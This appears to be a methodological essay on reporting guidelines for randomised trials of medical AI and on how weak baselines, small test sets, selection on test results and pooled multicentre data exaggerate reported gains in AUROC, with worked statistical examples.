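CONSORT-AI has no separate item on the control arm. Apart from the remark on poor-quality data, its only addition about that arm is in the explanation of item 5 (vi), which calls for a similar description of what information the control-arm doctors had and how they used it. The general CONSORT checklist covers the rest, and its 2010 version requires enough detail about the care in each arm for someone else to replicate it.

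The 2025 version also requires authors to report how the control care was actually delivered (item 24a) and what other care each arm received (item 24b). The expanded checklist accompanying the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) calls for authors to describe usual care where that is the control, and to justify their choice of comparator. TRIPOD+AI's main checklist has no equivalent to that justification.

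CONSORT is also stricter than TRIPOD+AI about how a gain is reported. Both the 2010 and 2025 versions require an effect estimate for each main outcome and a measure of its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. In the polyp trial, the interval for the 5-point gain runs from about −0.5 to 10.5 points, so the result is compatible with the detector having no effect. For yes-or-no outcomes, the 2025 checklist also requires both absolute and relative effects, which the 2010 one only recommended. The same result can be described as finding polyps in 5 more of every 100 patients or in one fifth more patients, and the second sounds much better.

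On sample size, the 2010 item requires only that authors explain how they determined it. The 2025 item also asks for "all assumptions", which the expanded checklist says include the result expected in each arm and the difference the trial was designed to detect, with reasons for both. With the usual settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a trial needs about 330 patients per arm to detect a rise from 25% to 35%, and about 1,250 to detect a rise from 25% to 30%. The polyp trial, with 500 per arm, had less than an even chance of detecting a real gain of 5 percentage points. A team that assumed a gain of 10 points to keep its trial affordable now has to justify that figure.

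A trial report can comply with every CONSORT-AI item even if the control arm is weak. Suppose the polyp trial's report fully describes the control care as one doctor with no second observer and a stated average inspection time. Suppose also that the hospital could have had a nurse watch the screen, and that this would have raised the control rate from 25% to 29%. The detector's gain would then have been 1 point rather than 5.

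Hopewell and colleagues, who developed CONSORT 2025, write that it contains no recommendations for designing trials and isn't meant for assessing their quality. According to a SPIRIT entry in the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials protocols*, a badly designed trial can address every checklist item by "fully describing its inadequate design features".

A full description still helps more here than in a model development paper, because a reader who sees that doctors in the control arm found polyps in 25% of patients can compare this rate with what good clinics achieve. An imperfect control can also be reasonable. If a hospital wants to know the effect of adding the detector to its existing care, that care is the right comparison, as long as the authors don't present the gain as an advantage over the best care available.

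### The mismatch with CONSORT 2025

CONSORT 2025 has 30 items in a new order. CONSORT-AI still uses the 2010 numbers, and only items 1a and 1b have kept theirs.

| CONSORT-AI item | Subject | Matching item in CONSORT 2025 | Subject of the old number in CONSORT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a,b | Type of model, intended use | 1a, 1b | Unchanged |
| 2a | Place in care, intended users | 6 | Trial registration |
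| 4a | Eligibility of patients and input data | 12a | Data sharing |
| 4b | Integration at the site | 11 | Data sharing |
| 5 | Version, input data, human involvement, output and its use | 13 | Funding and conflicts of interest |
| 19 | Performance errors | 27 | Staff access to the allocation sequence |
| 25 | Access to the system or code | 5a | Patients' characteristics at the start |

Item 25 of CONSORT-AI extends the CONSORT 2010 item on funding, which is now item 5a, but it fits better under the new item 4, on sharing data, code and other materials.

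Hopewell and colleagues state that authors should no longer use CONSORT 2010. They plan to work with the developers of the extensions to align them with CONSORT 2025, and until then they recommend using each extension in its current form. Anyone reporting an AI trial therefore has to complete the 2025 checklist for the trial and the 2020 checklist for the AI, and work out how their items correspond. SPIRIT-AI has the same problem because it extends SPIRIT 2013, which SPIRIT 2025 has replaced.

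Most of the work of updating CONSORT-AI to match CONSORT 2025 is clerical. *Reporting of dog-assisted intervention trials* describes an extension whose developers drafted it on the 2010 list, then mapped it to the 2025 list without needing to change any wording. A revision of CONSORT-AI might also remove some overlap, because CONSORT 2025 covers the qualifications of the people who deliver an intervention (item 12b) and whether they delivered it as planned (item 24a), which CONSORT-AI items 5 (iv) and 5 (vi) partly cover for AI.

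No revision of CONSORT-AI appears to have been published or announced by December 2026. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials*, with entries up to August 2026, includes updates of the extensions for acupuncture, herbal medicine and non-inferiority trials, but nothing for AI. The network's list for protocols has no update of SPIRIT-AI either. Developers don't have to register, so a revision could be under way unannounced. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they would keep monitoring the need for a revision.

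### What the items leave out for language models

The stronger reason to revise CONSORT-AI is that the kind of AI tested in trials has changed. In 2020 most medical AI detected or diagnosed disease, and Liu and colleagues expected this to have influenced their choice of items. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 trial reports published between 2022 and April 2026. Generative AI produces new text or images, and all but one of the trials tested a large language model. The reviewers tried to distinguish between items that authors had neglected, items that don't fit such systems, and information that no item covers.

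The system prompt is the clearest case of the last kind. It contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, given before any user types, and can set the reading level of the answers or forbid certain advice. Only 20 of the 74 reports provided it. No item mentions inference settings either. The best known is temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary when a question is repeated. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers submitted four emergency cases to GPT-4o 250 times each at five temperatures. With physical examination findings included, the model's leading diagnosis was right every time at temperature 0 and 89.4% of the time at temperature 1. Two trials of the same model with different prompts and temperatures are, in effect, trials of different interventions.

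The version item covers only part of the problem. "GPT-4" refers to a family of models that perform differently, and the company may update an off-the-shelf model without announcing it. Item 5 (i) calls for a report of any change during the trial, but a team can't report a change it doesn't know about. The 2020 group discussed systems that keep learning from new data but left them out on the grounds that medicine had no real examples yet. Silent updates by a vendor create much the same difficulty. Ko and colleagues recommend reporting the exact version, the dates of use and the method of access, because a public chat page may add hidden instructions or a web search that a direct software connection leaves out. A version number also doesn't identify any documents the system may search before it answers.

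The items on input data fit chatbot trials badly for a different reason. They suit scans and recordings, whose quality a team can define in advance. A chatbot's input is whatever the patient types, and it is hard to set a minimum standard for a patient's question. The item on poor-quality data applied to 72 reports, and none met it in full. Ko and colleagues would keep these items but reword them, so that authors state whether users typed freely, followed a template or went through a clinician, and what users were not allowed to enter.

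CONSORT arguably covers prompts without any addition, since it requires enough detail to replicate the intervention and the comparator, and nobody can replicate a chatbot without its prompt. But the 54 reports without a system prompt suggest that authors don't read it that way. Prompts also matter when the control arm uses a rival chatbot, because a team could neglect the rival's prompt and no CONSORT-AI item would reveal it.

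TRIPOD-LLM already covers model versions and prompts, but it wasn't written for randomised trials. Ko and colleagues propose bringing such requirements into an extension of CONSORT-AI, which would need its own consensus process.

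## How weak baselines and small test sets enlarge a gain

The same scan adds less to a good model than to a poor one, and a standard statistical model shows how much less.

### Why the gain depends on the baseline

Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, study pairs of markers, a marker being any measurement that helps to separate patients with a disease from patients without it. In their simplest case, each marker has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but its average is higher by μ in patients with the disease. Pick one patient at random from each group. The difference between their values has mean μ and variance 2, so the patient with the disease has the higher value with probability

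AUROC = Φ(μ/√2)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

If the two markers are uncorrelated within each group, the best combination multiplies each by its own μ and adds the results. On that combined scale, the groups are √(μ₁² + μ₂²) standard deviations apart, as in Pythagoras' theorem. Let z be the normal quantile of an AUROC, meaning the number for which Φ(z) equals that AUROC. Then the squares add:

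z²(combined) = z²(baseline) + z²(marker)

The baseline can be a whole model, because its risk score behaves like a single marker.

A marker with an AUROC of 0.70 has a z of 0.524, which squares to 0.275. A baseline of 0.60 has a squared z of 0.064, so the sum is 0.339, its root is 0.582, and the combined AUROC is about 0.72. For a baseline of 0.80, the sum is 0.708 + 0.275 = 0.983, its root is 0.992, and the combined AUROC is about 0.84. A baseline of 0.90 rises to about 0.92. The gain from the same marker therefore shrinks from about 0.12 to 0.04 to 0.02 as the baseline improves.

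Correlation between the marker and the baseline changes these figures. If ρ is the correlation within each group, the formula becomes

z²(combined) = (z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂)/(1 − ρ²)

Here is what the same marker would achieve under three values of ρ:

| Baseline AUROC | Combined, ρ = 0 | Combined, ρ = 0.3 | Combined, ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
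| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A modest positive correlation between the marker and a good baseline removes most of the gain, because the marker partly repeats information the baseline already contains. With a baseline of 0.80, the gain falls to zero when the correlation (ρ) reaches about 0.62.

Beyond that point the gain rises again. For example, a blood test might go up with both the disease and dehydration, while a second test measures only dehydration. The second test is useless alone (AUROC 0.50), but a model can use it to correct the first. If the two tests had a correlation of 0.5, adding the second would raise the AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.83. *Further insight into the incremental value of new markers* (Kerr, Bansal and Pepe, 2012) likewise shows that correlated markers can produce much bigger gains than uncorrelated ones.

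Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, simulated thousands of scenarios and found that gains shrank as the baseline improved. Gains were also smaller when the correlation between the marker and the existing predictor was 0.5 or 0.8 than when it was zero. These results seem to conflict with the dehydration example, but the simulations included only markers that raise a patient's risk when the existing predictor is held constant. With the dehydration test, the more dehydrated of two patients with the same blood test result is less likely to have the disease.

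A new marker adds most when it is negatively correlated with the predictors already in the model. *Microsimulation model to predict incremental value of biomarkers added to prognostic models* tests this in a simulation using data on 8,491 people from the research behind the Framingham risk score, a widely used score for cardiovascular disease. The original model had an AUROC of nearly 0.8. Uncorrelated markers raised it by 0.003 to 0.051, positively correlated markers by 0.002 to 0.024, and negatively correlated markers by 0.026 to 0.101. Many new markers track something doctors already measure, such as age or kidney function, so the ρ = 0.3 column is probably a better guide to practice than the ρ = 0 column.

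Austin and Steyerberg also give a real example from 8,635 patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. The new marker was whether a doctor had written the word "frail" in the patient's notes. Adding it to a model that predicted death within 30 days from age alone raised the AUROC from 0.636 to 0.641. Adding it to a score built from ten patient characteristics raised the AUROC from 0.753 to 0.754. Both gains are small, but the first is about five times the second.

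Kerr and colleagues reject the goal of a measure of added value that stays the same whatever the baseline. They seem right, since a marker that tells doctors nothing new has no added value, however well it performs alone. The usual advice is to improve the baseline instead. Course notes from SISCR (2017), a summer institute in clinical statistics, quote Kattan's principle from 2003 that a marker has to improve a prediction model that is already optimised.

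### How a baseline becomes weak

Researchers may leave a known predictor, such as age, out of both the baseline and the model that adds a new marker. Both models then perform worse, and the marker adds more to the weaker baseline. The marker may also act as a proxy for the missing predictor. For example, chest scans change with age, so a network that analyzes them can partly infer a patient's age. If the baseline lacks age, some of the gain credited to the scan comes from information the hospital already had.

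Leaving the baseline untuned enlarges the gain. In the pneumonia example, tuning would have raised the blood-test model's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.83, against 0.84 for the network with CT. Only the baseline is affected, so its full shortfall of 0.03 is added to the gain, which becomes 0.04 instead of 0.01. This also makes the scan look more informative than it is. If CT and the blood tests are uncorrelated, the formula gives CT alone an AUROC of about 0.70 for a rise from 0.80 to 0.84, but about 0.61, not much better than chance, for a rise from 0.83 to 0.84.

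Researchers sometimes copy the baseline's AUROC from another paper, or from a different split of the same dataset, instead of running the baseline on their own test patients. The two models are then tested on different patients, and some groups of patients are easier to rank than others. Even when both groups come from the same population, the AUROCs can differ by chance. With a standard error of 0.03, which is typical for 200 patients, the same model tested on two separate samples would get AUROCs at least 0.04 apart about a third of the time. If the copied baseline came from the harder sample, the new model could look 0.04 better without ranking patients any better.

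Simple recalibration raises or lowers an old score's predicted risks to match the frequencies observed locally, but keeps patients in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC. Skipping this step therefore can't enlarge a new model's gain in AUROC over the old score. It can enlarge the gain in calibration, net benefit or accuracy at a fixed threshold, since an old score that overstates every risk will flag too many patients.

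Refitting goes further and estimates new weights for the score's inputs, which changes how the score ranks patients. *Assessing the incremental predictive performance of novel biomarkers* reports that one biomarker raised AUROC by an average of 0.261 over a model with no predictors, 0.085 over a published risk score and 0.030 over a score with weights re-estimated in the study's own sample. Nearly two thirds of the apparent gain over the published score came from its outdated weights.

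A new model usually has this advantage because its developers fit it to patients like those in the test set, while the old score comes from another place and decade. Some researchers also change the old score. Tzoulaki (2009), in *Assessment of claims*, found that 49 of 79 studies of additions to the Framingham score had not calculated it as proposed, and *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* found larger gains where researchers had altered the score heavily.

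A study that combines data sources can make its gain look larger by comparing the combined model with a model of only one source. Suppose a CT model has an AUROC of 0.70, a blood test model has 0.80, and a model combining both has 0.84. The combined model's gain is 0.14 over CT and 0.04 over the blood tests. If the study fits only the CT model for comparison, readers see the 0.14 and can't tell that a cheap blood test would have provided most of it. Feng calls a study completely benchmarked when every data source in the combined model also has its own separately fitted model, tested on the same patients.

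A study that leaves out some comparisons doesn't always have a weak baseline. If a hospital already runs a blood-test model and wants to know what CT would add, the right comparison is that model with and without CT. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* explains that the old markers should be compared with the old markers plus the new one, rather than with the new one alone. Comparing the blood-test model with a CT-only model would instead test whether the hospital could drop the blood tests.

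### When the score in use is the right baseline

A weak baseline can be the right comparison when a hospital is deciding whether to adopt a model, because the hospital has to choose among the options it has. If its doctors use a twenty-year-old score with outdated weights, the new model would replace that score, so the model should be compared with the score as the doctors use it. A better regression can't help patients until someone builds it, and many hospitals have neither the data nor the statisticians to do that.

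That argument holds only for the decision to adopt. Suppose the hospital's score has an AUROC of 0.76, a model refitted on the same blood tests would reach 0.83, and the model with CT reaches 0.84. The hospital would gain 0.08 by switching to the model with CT, but CT adds only 0.01 of that, because refitting on the blood tests alone would gain 0.07.

Developers of the CT model already have the blood results and outcomes for their patients, so they could fit the blood-test model in very little extra time. That would give the hospital a third option, which is cheaper than the CT model and spares patients the radiation. A paper that recommends adopting a new model should therefore compare it with both the score in use and the best model that doesn't need the new test. If the hospital can't provide the software or maintenance that the blood-test model needs, the authors have a good reason to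 prefer the old score as the baseline, but they should state that reason.

A strong baseline can also make a useful marker look worthless. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes that a marker with a statistically significant effect often barely moves the AUROC when the baseline is already high. A small change in AUROC can hide a larger change in how many cases are detected. In an example from Bansal and Pepe, the blood marker CA-125 has an AUROC of about 0.70 for detecting ovarian cancer two years before symptoms lead to a diagnosis. At a threshold that falsely flags 5% of healthy women, it finds about 18% of the cancers. Adding an equally good, uncorrelated marker would raise the AUROC only to 0.77, but the two together would find about 28% of the cancers at the same false-positive rate.

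This is a good reason to report net benefit, or detection at a relevant threshold, alongside AUROC, but it doesn't justify weakening the baseline, because the doctor still needs to know what the marker adds to the information already available.

### Chance in a small test set

Even against a perfect baseline, a gain measured on a few hundred patients is partly luck. When both models make predictions for the same patients, the standard error of the gain is

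SE(gain) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two models' results and r is the correlation between those results. The formula works for AUROC, accuracy or any other measure, but authors rarely report r.

For accuracy, there is a way to avoid r, which is to count the patients on whom exactly one of the two models is right. These are the discordant cases. If the new model alone is right on b patients, the old model alone is right on c, and the test set has n patients, then

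SE(gain) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For example, a new model might be right on 170 of 200 test patients (85%) and the old one on 166 (83%). If they disagree on 20 patients, the new model is right on 12 of these and the old one on 8. The gain is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of √(20 − 16/200)/200, or 0.0223, and a 95% interval from about −2.4 to +6.4 points.

Both models were right or both were wrong on the other 180 patients, so only the remaining 20 can help show which model is better. One model was right on 12 of those and the other on 8, and a fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least that uneven about half the time. A paper could still put the 85% accuracy in bold and write that its model outperformed the previous best.

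Readers can't calculate this interval if a paper reports only the two accuracies. A gain of 4 patients could come from as few as 4 discordant cases, if the new model was right in all of them, which would give an interval of roughly 0 to 4 points. It could also come from as many as 64, if the models never made a mistake on the same patient, which would give an interval of roughly −6 to 10 points. Authors could let readers calculate the interval by also reporting b and c.

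The formula also gives the test set size a study needs. If the models still disagree on 10% of patients, an observed gain of 1 point needs about 3,800 patients before its interval excludes zero. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, reach a similar answer with a Bayesian analysis, which estimates the probability that the new method is actually no better than the old one. They calculate that bringing this probability below 5% for a gain of 1 point takes at least 4,000 test images, eight times the 500 typical of classification papers at a large imaging conference. Because papers rarely report how often two models are right on the same image, they had to estimate this from other data, but their conclusions held across a range of plausible values.

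A study planned to detect a real gain of 1 point needs even more patients, because the gain measured in the sample will often be smaller. For an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero, the team would need nearly 8,000 patients, or about 2,000 if the real gain is 2 points.

DeLong's test for comparing AUROCs has a known problem with nested regression models, where the second model is the first plus one new marker. *Testing the incremental predictive accuracy of new markers (2013)* strongly recommends against ROC-based tests in that case because they are badly biased. Researchers can instead test whether the marker is associated with the outcome after adjusting for the existing predictors, then report the change in AUROC to describe how much the marker helps.

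### Selection on the test set

A small test set enlarges the measured gain, on average, when a team tries several options and keeps the one that scores best. If the team tests one new model once, the result is about as likely to be too low as too high.

A team might build ten variants of its model, with different network depths or image sizes, that are all exactly as good as the baseline. It measures each on the test set with a standard error of 0.02, which for AUROC corresponds to roughly 450 patients. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten results will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best variant will look about 0.03 better than the baseline. The average excess would be 0.011 with two variants and 0.050 with a hundred.

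The variants' errors on the same test patients are correlated, because every variant tends to get the difficult patients wrong. If the correlation is 0.6, the excess for ten variants falls from 0.031 to about 0.019, which is still nearly half of the typical gain that Feng found in published studies. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this excess, because it is calculated as if the best-scoring variant were the only model the team tried.

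Picking the best of several model variants by their test results exaggerates the gain because teams usually do this only for their own model. If a team tried ten variants of its model and ten of the baseline on the same test patients and kept the best of each, both AUROCs would be too high by a similar amount, and the difference between them would be roughly fair. Weak baselines and selection often occur together because a team that works on its own model but not on the baseline improves the model and also gives it more chances to score well by luck.

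Selection can begin before anyone builds a model. In *Assessing the performance of prediction models*, Steyerberg and colleagues (2010) warn that researchers often pick new markers from a large set because those markers had the strongest association with the outcome in one study, which makes expectations too optimistic. Of Tzoulaki's 79 studies, 15 modelled the additional predictor in more than one way but presented only the best-fitting version or the AUROC of a single model.

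Selection can also happen after the study, when authors or journals favour statistically significant results. In the earlier example with 200 patients and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of a gain in AUROC was about 0.027, so an observed gain had to reach 0.053 to be significant. If the true gain were 0.01, about 6% of such studies would find a significant improvement, and each would overstate the gain at least fivefold.

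Researchers can avoid inflating a gain through their own selection by choosing among variants with cross-validation or a separate tuning set, settling on one, and then using the test set once. This is difficult with small datasets, because every patient set aside for testing is one fewer to learn from. Nobody outside the team can check how often it looked at the test results, either. Steyerberg and colleagues recommend comparing the models with and without the marker on fully independent, external data. This removes the benefit of earlier selection if the team fixes both models before it sees the new patients.

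## How data from several hospitals can enlarge a gain

Teams that have no independent patients to test on often pool data from several hospitals. A multicentre study is strong evidence if the team compares the two models within each hospital, because the study is usually large and one hospital's scanner or record-keeping can't easily explain a result that appears at ten. But if the team ranks all the patients together, pooling can produce a gain that doesn't exist at any of the hospitals.

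### What "multicentre" guarantees

"Multicentre" means only that the patients came from more than one place. Wynants, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, looked at a registry of prediction models for cardiovascular disease, where 64% of the models published after 2000 used multicentre data. In a random sample of 50 such studies, the number of centres ranged from 2 to 5,473, with a median of 10. Only nine studies gave the number of patients at each centre, and 23 did not describe the type of centre or clinical setting. In 39 of the 50, the authors analysed the patients as if they had all come from one place.

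A study that lists many hospitals may also get most of its data from one. *Touchstone Benchmark* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested algorithms that outline organs on CT scans. It used 5,903 test scans from 11 hospitals, but 5,160 of them came from Johns Hopkins Hospital, and it reported the results on those scans separately. For several algorithms, the score for the same organ differed by 15% or more between test sets, and a single average over all the scans would mostly have reflected the results at Johns Hopkins.

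Hospitals that join studies also differ from those that don't. Wynants and colleagues point out that participating hospitals often specialise in the disease, and that their patients without the disease may have been referred there because they had many risk factors. Good results at a dozen university hospitals are a reason to expect good results at another, but weak evidence for a general practice. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't solve this. In *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* (2021), de Jong, Moons and colleagues note that even models from large combined datasets often need local revision, because the usual methods ignore differences between settings in how predictors relate to the outcome.

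### What each design measures

Teams with multicentre data can test a model in several ways, which estimate different things.

| Design | Test patients | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of pooled data | New patients from the training hospitals | Performance on future patients at those hospitals |
| Hold-out of whole hospitals | Everyone from a few hospitals left out of training | Performance at those few hospitals |
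| Leave-one-centre-out evaluation | Each hospital in turn | Average performance at a new hospital of the same kind, and how much it varies |
| Separate external cohort | Patients collected independently of the training data | Performance of the finished model in that setting |

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises researchers to decide what will be new when people use the model, and then split the data accordingly. A random split is reasonable for a group of hospitals that will use the model only on their own future patients, but it is the wrong test for a company that wants to sell it to other hospitals.

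Holding out whole hospitals is closer to what the company needs, but the result depends on which hospitals the team left out, and the model can't learn from them. Leave-one-centre-out evaluation, which statisticians call internal-external cross-validation, avoids both problems because it tests on each hospital in turn, and the team can then fit the final model on all the data. Collins and colleagues recommend it over splitting by hospital and cite a model that predicts deterioration in patients with covid-19. Its developers had 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK and left out one region at a time. The AUROC was consistent, between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region.

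Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested how well these methods predict performance at a new source. They used 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources in China, the US and Europe. They trained four kinds of model on four sources, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each source. Before each test, they estimated the result from the training sources alone. On average, ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the sources at random, overestimated the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the model. Leaving out one source at a time was off by 0.03 or less, but its individual estimates were more scattered for most models.

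Errors of this kind don't necessarily cancel when a team subtracts one AUROC from another. Ordinary cross-validation overstated one neural network's AUROC, averaged over 17 diagnoses, by 0.11 and logistic regression's by 0.05, so it would have overstated the network's gain by about 0.065. When Leinonen and colleagues merged all the diagnoses into a single AUROC, logistic regression had the larger error, so the network's gain would have looked too small. These estimates are rough because they come from only five sources.

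A separate external cohort is the most convincing test of whether a finished model works in a particular new setting. But a gain at one external hospital may not carry over to another.

### Pooled and within-centre AUROC

Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 patients each. At hospital A, 10% of the patients have the disease, and at hospital B, a specialist centre, 50% do. A model has learned only to recognise which hospital a patient attends, so it gives everyone at A a risk of 10% and everyone at B a risk of 50%. It can't rank patients within either hospital, so its AUROC is 0.50 in both.

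To get the pooled AUROC, pair each of the 600 patients who have the disease with each of the 1,400 who don't. That makes 840,000 pairs:

| Patient with the disease | Patient without it | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital B | Hospital A | 500 × 900 = 450,000 | All |
| Hospital A | Hospital B | 100 × 500 = 50,000 | None |
| Hospital A | Hospital A | 100 × 900 = 90,000 | Tied, counted as half |
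| Hospital B | Hospital B | 500 × 500 = 250,000 | Tied, counted as half |

The pooled AUROC is (450,000 + 170,000)/840,000, or 0.74. Many readers would consider a model with that AUROC decent, though this one is useless to a doctor at either hospital.

The pooled figure is high because 60% of the pairs contain one patient from each hospital, and the model ranks 90% of those correctly. In general,

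pooled AUROC = w × within-centre AUROC + (1 − w) × between-centre AUROC

where w is the share of pairs in which both patients come from the same centre. The within-centre figure is an average over those pairs.

Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give a formula for the AUROC of a model that knows only where each patient came from:

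AUROC(centre only) = [Σ PⱼNₖ (over centres with pⱼ > pₖ) + ½ Σ PⱼNₖ (over centres with pⱼ = pₖ)] / PN

Pⱼ is the number of patients with the disease at centre j, Nₖ is the number without it at centre k, and pⱼ and pₖ are the outcome rates at those centres. P and N are the totals. The second sum includes pairs from the same centre. The calculation needs only a table of patient counts. If the two hospitals had outcome rates of 10% and 20%, the formula would give 0.60. If the rates were equal, it would give 0.50.

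Polak and colleagues applied the formula to five collections of speech recordings for training models to detect depression. The share of depressed speakers ranged from 11% to 52%, so knowing the collection alone gave an AUROC of 0.70. A simple classifier identified a recording's collection from its sound at least 97.5% of the time. Models that predicted depression reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.73 with a random split of the 590 speakers. The same kinds of model reached only 0.43 to 0.48, no better than guessing, when one whole collection was left out at a time.

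To test whether the unequal rates were responsible, they removed speakers until every collection had about the same rate. For one model, the gap between the two tests fell from 0.21 to 0.02. Removing the same number of speakers without changing the rates left the gap at 0.21. They warn against subtracting the centre-only AUROC from a model's AUROC to measure how much of it is real, since a model may use only part of the shortcut. The collections also differed in language, so the shortcut was probably easier to find than it would be among similar hospitals.

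Scans and records also differ between hospitals, for example in image resolution or the choice of blood tests, and a model can use these differences even when no column names the hospital. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a classifier given only file properties such as image size and file size, not the X-rays themselves, identified pneumonia in children with 99% balanced accuracy within the training data but 50% on the official test set.

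van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue that the within-centre figure matters most when a model supports decisions inside a centre. A doctor at hospital B has to decide which of B's patients to treat, and it doesn't help to know that they are all at higher risk than patients at A. The pooled AUROC would be the right measure for someone who has to rank patients across hospitals, for instance to allocate scarce beds in a region. Knowing a hospital's outcome rate also makes predicted risks more accurate on average. But it takes no scan or neural network to find out that rate.

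### When only the new model can recognise the hospital

A shortcut enlarges the gain only when the new model can use it more than the baseline can. Often the baseline can't use it at all, because the team trains the new model on data from all the hospitals but compares it with a published score with fixed weights or a model trained at one site.

Return to hospitals A and B, and suppose the baseline is an old score based on blood tests, with an AUROC of 0.70 at each. The scores of patients with the disease have the same distribution at both hospitals, and so do the scores of patients without it, so the pooled AUROC is 0.70 as well. The team adds a chest scan that carries no information about the disease but does reveal the hospital. With normally distributed scores, as in the formulas for combining markers, the best model that uses both has these results:

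| Model | AUROC at A | AUROC at B | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Blood-test score, unchanged | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Blood-test score plus scan | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The team could report a gain of 0.12, nearly three times the median Feng found, even though the scan helps nobody. The confidence interval would be narrow because the study has 2,000 patients.

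Recalibrating the old score separately at each hospital would remove the gain. Simple recalibration normally can't change the AUROC, but here it raises everyone's risk at B relative to everyone's at A. The order of patients within each hospital stays the same, while the pooled ranking changes and the old score's AUROC also rises to 0.82. *Prediction models for clustered data* reports a similar effect in a simulation, where letting a regression model use the centre raised the overall c-index (equivalent to AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes) from 0.79 to 0.82.

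Pooling can also lower a fixed score's AUROC. If the laboratory at hospital B measured everyone's blood result one standard deviation too low, the old score would still have an AUROC of 0.70 at each hospital but only 0.57 in the pooled data. A new model trained on data from both hospitals could learn to correct for the low measurements, and the apparent gain would then be 0.25.

*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* (Schjerven, Ingeström and colleagues, 2024) compared several new models for predicting high blood pressure in 17,852 Norwegians with a risk model from the American Framingham study. The Framingham model had poor net benefit as published, but came close to the best new model after simple recalibration to the Norwegian data. Without recalibration, the new models would have appeared to offer a large gain in net benefit that came mostly from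 the difference between the two countries.

A model trained on data from many hospitals can outperform models that each hospital trained alone simply because it had more data. Studies of federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records, often make this comparison. In *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), with data spread over 50 sites, the average AUROC rose from 0.54 for local models to 0.64 for the shared one. A model trained on all the data in one place had 0.66. The gain over local models shows that the local datasets were too small, which is useful for those hospitals to know, but it doesn't show that the shared model's design is better than a simpler one.

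Testing the design requires a simpler model trained on the same data. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) includes one. Across three institutions, a large model trained on all the institutions' records had only a limited advantage over a logistic regression trained on the same records. The federated versions didn't consistently beat models that each institution trained on all of its own data.

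Gains over local models also tend to be largest where the local model is worst. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), the correlation between a centre's own AUROC and its gain from the shared model was −0.74. Part of this correlation is the usual effect of a weak baseline, and part is probably chance, since a centre whose local result is low by bad luck will automatically show a larger gain.

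### The hospital as the unit of evidence

Suppose a team compares its model with a fair baseline in five hospitals and finds gains in AUROC of 0.06, 0.04, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.05. The mean gain is 0.03. If each hospital tested 1,000 patients, half of them with the disease, each gain would have a standard error of about 0.012, under the same assumptions as the earlier examples. Treating the 5,000 patients as one sample gives a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.04, which looks conclusive.

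That interval describes the average gain at these five hospitals. Most readers want to know about the gain at other hospitals, and for that question the study has only five observations. Patients at one hospital share its scanners, laboratory, doctors and coding habits, so another thousand patients from the same hospital would show little about how the model performs elsewhere. The standard deviation of the five gains is 0.029, and the standard error of their mean is 0.029/√5, or 0.013. With five observations the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, and the interval becomes −0.01 to 0.07, which includes zero.

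The usual way to formalise this is a random-effects model, which comes from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies. Here each hospital counts as a study:

observed gain at hospital k = θₖ + eₖ, where eₖ ~ N(0, sₖ²)

θₖ ~ N(μ, τ²)

The measured gain at hospital k is θₖ + eₖ, where θₖ is the true gain and eₖ is the chance error from testing a limited number of patients, with standard error sₖ. The true gains vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ. The estimate of μ is a weighted mean in which each hospital has weight 1/(sₖ² + τ²), so when the true gains differ a lot between hospitals, large hospitals get only slightly more weight than small ones.

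A confidence interval for μ shows how well the study has pinned down the average. A hospital that is thinking of buying the model needs a prediction interval, which is a range for the true gain at one new, similar hospital. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, give this formula:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

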